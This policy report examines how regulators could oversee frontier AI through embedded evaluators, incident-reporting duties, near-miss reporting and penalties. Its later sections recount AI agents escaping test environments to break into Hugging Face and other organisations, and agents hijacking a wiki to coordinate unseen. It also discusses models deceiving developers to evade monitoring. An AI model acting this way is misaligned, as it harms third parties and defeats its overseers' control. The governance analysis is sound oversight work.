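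Suppose eight lenders use the same model, each reviews 50 decisions a week, and an update doubles the error rate at all of them. Each lender alone would take eight weeks to notice. Together they review 400 decisions a week, so they could notice within one week if someone pooled the results. The model's provider is the obvious choice to do this, but the lenders are competitors and may not want a common supplier to hold their error rates. Pooling can also hide a fault. If one lender's data feed breaks, the provider's own tests will look normal, and the other seven lenders' results will dilute the bad ones in the pooled data.

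Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm, and that providers and deployers may be unable to detect harm that is spread thinly over many people. Detecting it then depends on complaints from the people affected. The Act's separate duty to report serious incidents helps only after someone has noticed one. A supervisor could require the software company and all eight lenders to send it the same few measures every month, so that it could compare them without collecting any individual's file.

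### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

A regulator that doesn't want to rely on a company's data can station its own staff at the company. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began doing this in the late 1970s and expanded the programme after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. It normally assigns at least two resident inspectors to each site with an operating reactor. They visit the control room, watch tests, inspect equipment and read the plant's fault reports.

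The operator must give the inspectors an office and the same immediate access as its regular employees, subject to the usual security and radiation rules. Staff may not tell one another that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. This makes it harder for the operator to behave well only during inspections. Auditors of AI systems try to solve the same problem with canaries and hidden queries.

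Resident inspectors report what they find, and the NRC grades each finding by its importance for safety. The agency itself can then add inspections, impose a fine or order the plant to shut down. To keep inspectors from growing too close to the people they watch, the NRC has long limited postings at one site to seven years, and it restricts staff ownership of shares in the companies it regulates.

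Inspectors on site can still miss a serious fault. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had built up over several years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The US Government Accountability Office concluded in 2004 that the NRC's inspections and assessments had given the agency inaccurate and incomplete information about the plant's condition.

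### Examiners in large banks

US bank supervisors keep teams of examiners at the largest banks throughout the year. Examiners can read a bank's records, test individual loans and question managers. They give the bank a confidential rating and list the faults it must correct. Their agencies can issue binding orders, fine the bank and remove its managers.

A 1983 office move provides some evidence that examinations reduce risk-taking by banks. The office that supervised savings banks in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, but few of its examiners moved with it, and examinations dropped sharply. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021) that savings banks in those states then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere. In Gujarat, by contrast, doubling inspections had little effect on pollution. The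 two results are compatible if the first inspections have most of the effect, or if a bank examiner's warning has more influence than a pollution inspector's.

The main worry about permanent examiners is that they come to see things as the bank does. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its supervisors had missed so much. Beim's 2009 report described excessive deference to the banks, and one employee told him of seeing it develop within three weeks. In 2014 ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs and later dismissed. In the recordings, supervisors hesitated to press the bank over a deal that one of them considered "legal but shady". The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations.

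The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, generally replaces its lead examiner at a large bank after about five years. Since 2004, US law has also barred senior examiners from working for a bank they examined until a year after they leave the agency. Congress added this restriction after the lead examiner at Riggs Bank took a job there.

Rotation loses knowledge, because a new examiner needs months to learn how a bank works. Much of what an evaluator learns at an AI company goes out of date within a year or two, so shorter postings would lose less knowledge there than at a bank. Finding replacements would be the bigger difficulty, because few people can do the job.

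Examiners who find faults may still not get them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called on every frontier AI company to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, citing bank supervisors as a precedent (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this, and METR's team started in October.

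METR has access similar to a resident inspector's, but without comparable enforcement power. Karpf (2026) argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, too little independence and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke.

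Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Those conditions are easy to check, but friendships are hard to avoid in such a small field. METR deserves credit for the disclosure, but a regulator would probably have to bring in people from outside that circle. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, which is discussing a similar role at Anthropic, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests also matter alongside access.

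At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for frontier development. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government could block training or releases.

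The power to block a model would partly answer Karpf's objection, because an evaluator's warning could then stop a training run. The law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators, who can dismiss them and whether they report directly to the government. If the company still makes these decisions, it will have the same hold over evaluators in its offices as Gujarat's factories had over their auditors.

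Other proposals in 2026 called for outside evaluation without necessarily placing anyone inside a company. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, would require frontier developers to bring in one or more qualified outsiders to publish their own assessment of the company's tests and risk reports. In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

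Massachusetts may require independent evaluators to test the most capable AI models for catastrophic risk. Its Senate passed the requirement in July as part of an economic development bill, but the House version omits it. According to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026), the bill was still under negotiation in early December and will fail if the two chambers do not agree by 5 January.

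### Whether such rules favour large companies

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies want rules their smaller rivals can't afford. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, but the many small custom models that businesses use could not support them. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had made a similar point about certification in July, saying that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the necessary lawyers, security teams and government contacts.

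The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules apply to everyone. Suppose a team of six evaluators costs $3 million a year. That is less than 0.005 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, which was running at $65 billion a year in August, but 15 per cent of the revenue of a start-up that takes in $20 million a year.

Amodei had answered the same charge in August, before the November plan, saying that Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting companies below a certain size (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Anthropic's June framework would cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, if the developer earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development (Quartz, 2026). For a company that just passes the revenue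 threshold, the six evaluators would cost 0.6 per cent of revenue. Such thresholds greatly weaken the fixed-cost argument, though legislators would have to update them as developers learn to train capable models with less computing.

Kahn accepts that large companies find compliance easier but doubts that this eliminates competition, pointing out that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000. The comparison is rather loose because frontier AI companies also have to pay for large amounts of computing, but that cost probably keeps out more new companies than the cost of evaluators does.

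VandeHei and Allen also note that safety advocates have long worried about small models, especially ones that people can download and customise until few safeguards remain. This worry is a reason to regulate small models, but it also weakens Amodei's defence, because the exemptions that protect small companies would leave some of those models without an evaluator. Even without the exemptions, inspectors at the developer would help little once other people run the model on their own machines.

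The lender's software supplier would fall far below any of these thresholds, so no evaluator would work in its offices. But if the lender is a large bank, it may already have examiners on site. They could read the loan model's logs, check the weekly sample of reviewed decisions and ask why nobody acted on the last alarm, if their agency hires people who understand such models.

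## Reporting incidents to a regulator

Few AI companies have an on-site examiner who can ask why nobody acted on an alarm. At the others, a regulator usually learns of a failure only if somebody reports it, and the company responsible tends to know the most about it. The EU and several US states have therefore required companies to report their most serious failures.

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) break a duty to report incidents into an authority that receives the report, an event that triggers it, a deadline, and a consequence for failing to report. They argue that nobody can enforce the duty in practice if any of these is missing. The authority also needs enough detail to understand the failure and the power to act on it.

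### Events that trigger a report

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The harm must have happened, so near misses do not count.

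If an update made the hypothetical lender's loan model discriminate unlawfully against one group, the software company would have to report it as a breach of fundamental rights. But this kind of discrimination becomes apparent only when someone compares many decisions, so it may be hard to say on what day the incident happened or when the company became aware of it.

California's SB 53 uses a different term, "critical safety incident", which covers:

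- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a frontier model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

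Under California's definition, only deception by a model is reportable before anyone suffers harm. If someone stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft until somebody was hurt as a result. New York's RAISE Act originally set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Sidhu and colleagues note that the amended act adopts California's definition instead.

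### Deadlines

Article 73 gives a provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after becoming aware of it, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. The two-day limit also applies to a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. If the software company had sold its discriminatory loan model to lenders in four countries, it might have two days to report instead of 15.

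The reporting deadlines are maximums. Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the duty to report begins once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has established that its system caused it, or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The provider may send an incomplete report first and finish it later. A deployer that notices a serious incident must tell the provider and the authority.

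Under Article 55, a company whose general-purpose model poses systemic risk must also tell the AI Office about any serious incident "without undue delay", but the article sets no number of days. A court could surely find that a company that waited a year had delayed unduly, so Schwab and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that a company can never be said to have missed the deadline. But a delay of three weeks would be much harder to judge. The EU's voluntary code of practice gives companies that have signed it two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for other serious harm.

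SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. When New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, her office said developers would have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it had occurred.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline | Who receives the report | Applies from |
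|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Provider of a high-risk system | 2, 10 or 15 days | National authority | December 2027 for stand-alone systems |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | January 2026 |
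| New York, RAISE Act | Developer of frontier models | 72 hours | The state | January 2027 |

Schwab and colleagues count Article 73 as already in force. That may be formally correct, but the article will have little effect until the postponed duties for high-risk systems apply.

### What the report contains and who reads it

A report under SB 53 can be very short. The developer must give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a short, plain statement, and say whether it involved internal use of a frontier model. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) list what an authority would want to know after a serious failure: how the company detected it and how long that took, whether anything similar had happened before, how hard it was to stop, and what has to change before the company restarts the work. California's form would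 cover almost none of this, and Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers to get the rest.

The European Commission has published a more detailed template for incidents involving general-purpose models. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that filing a report does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. Latham & Watkins describe the draft template for high-risk systems as extensive and advise companies to keep their documentation current, since they will have little time to assemble it after an incident.

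The public can read hardly any of these reports because California exempts them from its public-records law. The state may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). Even then, the reports may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish a yearly summary of the incidents reported to it.

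Article 73 and SB 53 also differ in what they require after a report. Under Article 73, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The authority has seven days from the report to take appropriate measures, which can include restricting the system or withdrawing it from the market. SB 53 doesn't require the Office of Emergency Services to investigate anything. Arnold and Llerena worry that information will go to a state agency that can do little with it, particularly when the danger concerns national security.

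### How authorities learned of the summer 2026 incidents

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had already told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), but did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

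This announcement led Anthropic to search its own test records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on 23 July, and by the next day staff had found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and the public on 30 July. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by then had noticed anything.

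Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's public account mentions telling a regulator. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that OpenAI informed the AI Office. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, quotes a Commission official who told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before going public. The article is weak evidence because it is unsigned, but the two sources agree about OpenAI.

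The police heard from a victim, and the AI Office heard from the companies, to which it later sent formal requests for information. No authority is known to have discovered any of the incidents itself. If Anthropic had not searched, its three incidents might still be unknown, since the victims had not noticed the attacks and could hardly have reported them. Older reporting laws are also limited because they depend on someone noticing the incident. EU data protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data, but only from when the organisation learns of it.

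### Whether the laws required a report

Article 73 did not apply because general-purpose models under test are not high-risk systems, and New York's act had not taken effect. Only SB 53 and Article 55 could have applied.

Arnold and Llerena concluded that OpenAI was "arguably" not required to report the Hugging Face breach under the definition of a reportable incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Nobody had been injured, so only the clause on deception could apply. The models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but the public accounts at the time did not show whether they had tried to hide this. The test was arguably not "designed to elicit" the behaviour, since OpenAI meant to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the damage was limited.

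An authority would need a detailed account of the breach to decide whether these conditions were met, but a reporting law is meant to provide that account. The Claude incidents seem even further from the definition, because Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they had no internet access, and it found no deliberate attempt to escape.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, has criticized this gap (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revive parts of the vetoed bill (CalMatters, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop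 new AI safety plans*).

The EU's AI Act exempts research, testing and development of a model before its provider puts it on the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". MLex (2026) reports that lawmakers and legal experts disagree over whether the law needs updating, because it is unclear how the exemption applies when a model escapes from a closed test and affects real systems.

Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, reads the Act as exempting testing before release and links the Article 55 duty to market access. The Act's definition of real-world testing gives this reading some support, because an accidental escape hardly fits it. The definition covers temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data.

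Bastians and Herbosch disagree, arguing that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but they warn that future ones may not be. One argument for their view is that the exemption covers only models that are not yet on the market. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI was testing a product as well as a prototype. Claude Opus 4.7, one of the models in Anthropic's incidents, may also have been on sale there. The purpose of the exemption also supports their view. Legislators can exempt laboratory tests because those tests endanger nobody outside the laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once a model enters another company's systems.

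The wording supports Küsters's view on the prototype, but the purpose supports Bastians and Herbosch's. Nobody has had to decide which view is correct, because both companies apparently informed the Commission anyway. A less cooperative company could rely on the exemption and not inform the Commission.

### A report without a clear deadline

Another OpenAI case tested the reporting system in September. In the spring, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki and exchanged messages there for two months, producing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September and called it misalignment, although its leadership had known about it for weeks.

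OpenAI has also sent the Commission an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson said such reports had to be precise about remedies, but would not say when this one arrived. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

It is also unclear whether any reporting deadline applied. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, but the code's deadlines depend on the type of harm, and nobody has shown that the wiki takeover caused measurable harm. The Commission might still learn a lot from the incident, since agents that coordinate for two months without their developer stopping them could do something worse next time. OpenAI promised a framework for disclosing such events, but unless the law changes, the company will decide which seemingly harmless failures to disclose.

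### The argument over near misses

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. On 27 June, weeks before the Hugging Face breach became public, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff investigated and decided that the test did not need to stop. If the activity had ended there, none of the laws in the table would clearly have required a report.

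Near misses are useful because they happen more often than accidents and often have the same causes. Other companies can also learn from them. Anthropic found its April incident only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. If Anthropic had found and shared the incident in April, OpenAI might have checked its own test environment before July. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, also found cases when it looked. It recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people across ten test runs, according to Schwab and colleagues.

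The main objection to requiring companies to report events that could have caused harm is the volume of reports. An agency that received every alert from companies' monitoring software would learn little. Companies would also have to decide what could have caused harm, which is a matter of opinion. And a duty to report whatever a company finds may discourage it from looking. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if only a risk assessment can trigger a report, and the law sets no minimum standard for assessments, a company has a reason to skip them or do them badly.

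No instrument in Schwab and colleagues' survey makes it mandatory to report near misses. The EU's code of practice defines near misses, but a provider has to act only if it judges that there are reasonable grounds to believe its case for the model's safety has been materially undermined. South Korea's voluntary guidance sets a lower threshold for financial companies, which should report as soon as an AI incident that could threaten the financial system may occur.

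To keep the burden low, Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine less urgent events into periodic, anonymous reports. They would make events reportable if they are unexpected, reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology or hacking, or expose a security failure. The June alert would probably have qualified. "Unexpected" is vague, but the burden of a mistake is tolerable, since the company would only have to write another paragraph in a quarterly report.

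### Confidential reports from pilots

Aviation has collected reports of near misses for half a century. In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood what a landing clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach pilots at TWA.

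The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the collection of reports. NASA has no power to punish pilots. The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA a report with their name on a detachable strip.
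2. NASA's analysts read the report and may call the reporter with questions.
3. They return the strip as proof of filing and remove details that could identify anyone.
4. They send out warnings about urgent hazards and add reports to a public database.

The reporter gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. The pilot must have filed the report within ten days, must not have broken the rule deliberately, and must have no other violation on record from the previous five years. The immunity does not cover accidents, crimes or incompetence. The system has received more than two million reports.

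### Compulsory reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, ordered companies to report crashes in which an automated driving or driver-assistance system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Under a 2025 amendment, companies have five days to report the most serious crashes and must file monthly reports on many less serious ones involving fully automated vehicles. NHTSA publishes much of the data with the companies' names and can use it to open defect investigations. Companies get no immunity for reporting, and they risk fines if they omit information, as the robotaxi company Cruise did after a 2023 crash.

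Requiring companies to report crashes works reasonably well because crashes are hard to hide. There is usually a damaged car, and often a police report and a witness, so a company that stays silent runs a considerable risk of being caught. But a pilot who briefly flew at the wrong altitude may be the only person who knows. The FAA can't threaten that pilot effectively, so it offers something in return for a report.

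AI produces both kinds of event. If a medical system contributes to a patient's death, hospital staff and relatives will probably notice. An agent's escape from a test environment overnight is more like the pilot's mistake, because the only evidence may be in the company's logs.

### Why leniency brings reports but weakens deterrence

Suppose the software company discovers a fault in its loan model, and the supervisor would fine it €1 million if it knew. If the company doesn't report the fault, there is a 20 per cent chance that the supervisor will find out anyway. Silence then costs the company €200,000 on average and reporting costs €1 million, so a company that cares only about money will stay silent.

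The supervisor could waive the fine for companies that report promptly. Reporting would then cost almost nothing, and the supervisor would learn of the fault. But a company that expects a waiver has less reason to prevent faults. Alternatively, the supervisor could impose an extra penalty for concealment. With the same 20 per cent chance of discovery, this penalty would have to exceed €4 million on top of the fine, since 20 per cent of the combined €5 million is €1 million. If audits and inspections raised the chance of discovery to 50 per cent, an extra penalty of just over €1 million would be enough.

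Giving immunity to pilots who report their mistakes does little to weaken deterrence, because pilots are on the plane and so have another strong reason to be careful. A software company's managers do not suffer when their model wrongly refuses a loan, which is a good reason not to give AI companies as a whole the same immunity. It would be safer to protect individual employees who report honest mistakes, and companies that report near misses, while keeping penalties for serious harm and for concealment.

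India has moved furthest towards leniency. Indian guidelines propose a national database where AI incidents could be reported without threat of penalty, and a financial-sector committee recommends a "tolerant, good-faith approach". Schwab and colleagues found no other jurisdiction in their sample that had deliberately left out a penalty in order to encourage reports.

### How much companies report

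Schwab and colleagues surveyed 20 jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Ten of the jurisdictions had no reporting duty of their own. Nineteen provisions set no consequence for failing to report, and only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. Nine provisions applied to providers, and three of those were binding and in force, all in EU law. The survey leaves out the US and China and doesn't examine whether anyone follows the rules.

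In a May 2026 study of 480 failures from the AI Incident Database, Mumtaz and colleagues found no evidence of formal reporting for 82.9 per cent of the incidents serious enough for Article 73 of the AI Act to be relevant. This figure is not a rate of law-breaking, because the incidents go back to 2020, before the Act existed, and the study searched public accounts for keywords, which would miss a confidential report to an authority.

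The study also found that 87.5 per cent of the incidents that companies detected themselves showed signs of the monitoring that Article 72 requires, compared with 5.3 per cent of other incidents. Much of that gap probably comes from the method, because the researchers counted how an incident was detected as one of the signs of monitoring.

A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and automatic alerts alone would not be enough to find them. In a study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported 38.3 per cent of incidents. Regulators also need a channel for reports from users and employees. According to Sidley, SB 53 provides one by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public.

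### Why a rising count may be good news

The AI Incident Database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55 per cent. Some of the increase is probably real, because many more people used AI. But the database accepts submissions from the public and ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more, so the count depends partly on volunteers' effort. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents from news reports, so its count rises when journalists write more about AI.

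The count also depends on what the database treats as one incident. Anthropic described three incidents across six test runs. The OECD's monitor covers all three in a single entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), so the same events could add one, three or six to a total.

Reported incidents can rise even when actual incidents fall. Suppose 100 serious incidents happen in one year and companies report 20 per cent of them. The next year, after the regulator promises confidentiality, 80 happen and companies report half, so the number of reports doubles from 20 to 40. A regulator that treated this increase as a failure might tighten the rules and scare companies into reporting less.

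NHTSA's first release of crash data covered 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems that companies reported between July 2021 and May 2022. Tesla accounted for 273 of them. The agency warned against ranking companies by these figures. Tesla's cars automatically send crash data to the company, while some competitors learned of crashes only when a customer complained. The figures also weren't adjusted for how far each company's cars had driven.

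A regulator can tell whether a rise in reports reflects more reporting or more harm by watching events that are hard to hide. If reports of minor faults rise while deaths and lawsuits stay level, companies are probably reporting more. If both rise faster than use of the systems, harm is probably increasing. To make this comparison, somebody has to hold all the reports, and Schwab and colleagues found no body in their sample responsible for combining reports across providers. California's first yearly summary will cover several developers, but SB 53 defines incidents so narrowly that the summary may contain hardly any. A low number would therefore be poor evidence that frontier models are safe.

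## Penalties, whistleblowers and the capacity of regulators

A company that finds a failure in its own logs may save money by keeping quiet about it. To change that, lawmakers can raise the fine for staying silent, attach other consequences to it, or make it more likely that someone outside the company finds out.

### When concealment pays

Suppose a company gains B by hiding something, an authority has a probability p of finding out, and the fine would then be F. A company that cares only about money will hide it if

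B > p × F.

The AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the cap is €300 million. With a 10 per cent chance of detection, the expected fine is €30 million, and with a 50 per cent chance it is €150 million. If hiding a bad test result lets the company release a model early and earn an extra €100 million, it has a financial incentive to hide the result in the first case and disclose it in the second. The expected fine equals the extra earnings when the chance of detection is one in three.

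Large frauds in the US come to light at about that rate, according to *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023). The paper studied companies that had to change auditors when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed, which exposed frauds that might otherwise have stayed hidden. Nobody has a comparable estimate for AI. The rate could well be lower, since the only evidence of a failed test may be in the company's own files.

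If the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the fine would have to exceed €1 billion to outweigh a gain of €100 million. The Commission can't impose a fine that large, so it would have to improve detection.

The calculation also assumes that the Commission imposes the maximum fine. The Act requires it to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and to keep the fine proportionate. If a typical fine were a tenth of the cap, or €30 million, the company would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught. Fines also arrive years later, when the managers who gained from an early release may have changed jobs.

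Losing access to the market could cost the company far more than a fine. If it earns a fifth of its turnover in the EU, a three-month ban would cost it €500 million in sales. The effect on reputation is harder to estimate. Customers may leave a company that hid a fault, but some will also leave one that admits a fault, and hiding it postpones that loss. Confidential reporting therefore lets a company admit a fault with less risk of losing customers.

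The same 3 per cent cap applies to fines for breaching the main duties and for giving a misleading answer about that breach. A company whose breach could already bring a fine close to the maximum has little more to lose by lying, unless the Commission can fine it separately for the lie.

### From a request to a fine

The AI Office can increase the pressure on a provider of general-purpose models in steps:

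1. It requests documents and information under Article 91.
2. It evaluates the model under Article 92, if necessary with access to the weights.
3. Under Article 93, the Commission requests corrective measures. It can tell the provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. The provider may offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.
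4. Under the same article, the Commission can have the provider restrict access to the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.
5. Under Article 101, the Commission can impose a fine, after sending the provider its preliminary findings and allowing it to respond. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission can fine a company without going through every enforcement step. Stan points out that refusing a request for information is enough. Otherwise, a company could delay an investigation at the first step for as long as its lawyers could find objections to raise.

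In early December 2026 the Commission was still on that first step with OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had not fined anyone under these powers. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk describes urges it to take every step available to it, up to fines and removal from the market. Four months is not long for a new authority, and a court might overturn a rushed decision. Until the Commission imposes its first fine, companies can only guess at F.

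### American penalties

US states have set much lower maximum penalties. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups these laws with a similar one in Illinois. A $1 million penalty is 0.01 per cent of a $10 billion annual turnover. A state could seek a larger total by proving many violations, but a single concealed incident may count as only one or two.

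Several bills in Congress would instead impose daily penalties. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. It would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). It would also require developers to share new models with the government before releasing them (Grube, 2026, *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue*).

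Warner had already sponsored another bill, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). It would require developers to register frontier models and give their weights to the National Security Agency at least 21 days before release. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would fine developers for releasing an advanced model without taking part in a federal evaluation programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

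The table shows what each penalty would cost a company with a turnover of 10 billion, treating a dollar as equal to a euro.

| Law or bill | Penalty | Cost of one violation lasting a year | Share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to €300 million | 3% |
| California, SB 53 | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million | 0.01% |
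| New York, RAISE Act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million for a first violation | 0.01% |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Up to $250,000 per violation per day | Up to $91 million | 0.9% |
| Warner's earlier bill | At least $100,000 per day | At least $36.5 million | 0.4% |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | $1 million per day | $365 million | 3.7% |

The advantage of a daily penalty over a fixed one is that it grows the longer a company hides a violation, provided that days before discovery count. A company that kept quiet last month therefore still has a reason to report the violation today. However, the Schatz–Warner figure doesn't increase with the size of the company. A single violation would take 1,200 days to reach the EU's maximum of 300 million, while a start-up with a turnover of $20 million would owe a year's revenue after 80 days. That may be why the bill sets a maximum and leaves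 the amount open below it.

Schatz, Warner and Senator Andy Kim tried and failed to force a Senate vote on the bill. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation. The bill will lapse with the current Congress unless it passes by early January. Its sponsors may have better prospects in the next Congress because, as Uuk notes, the Democrats won both chambers in November.

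Congress could also reduce the existing penalties. A draft House bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call. The bill would probably suspend at least part of SB 53.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

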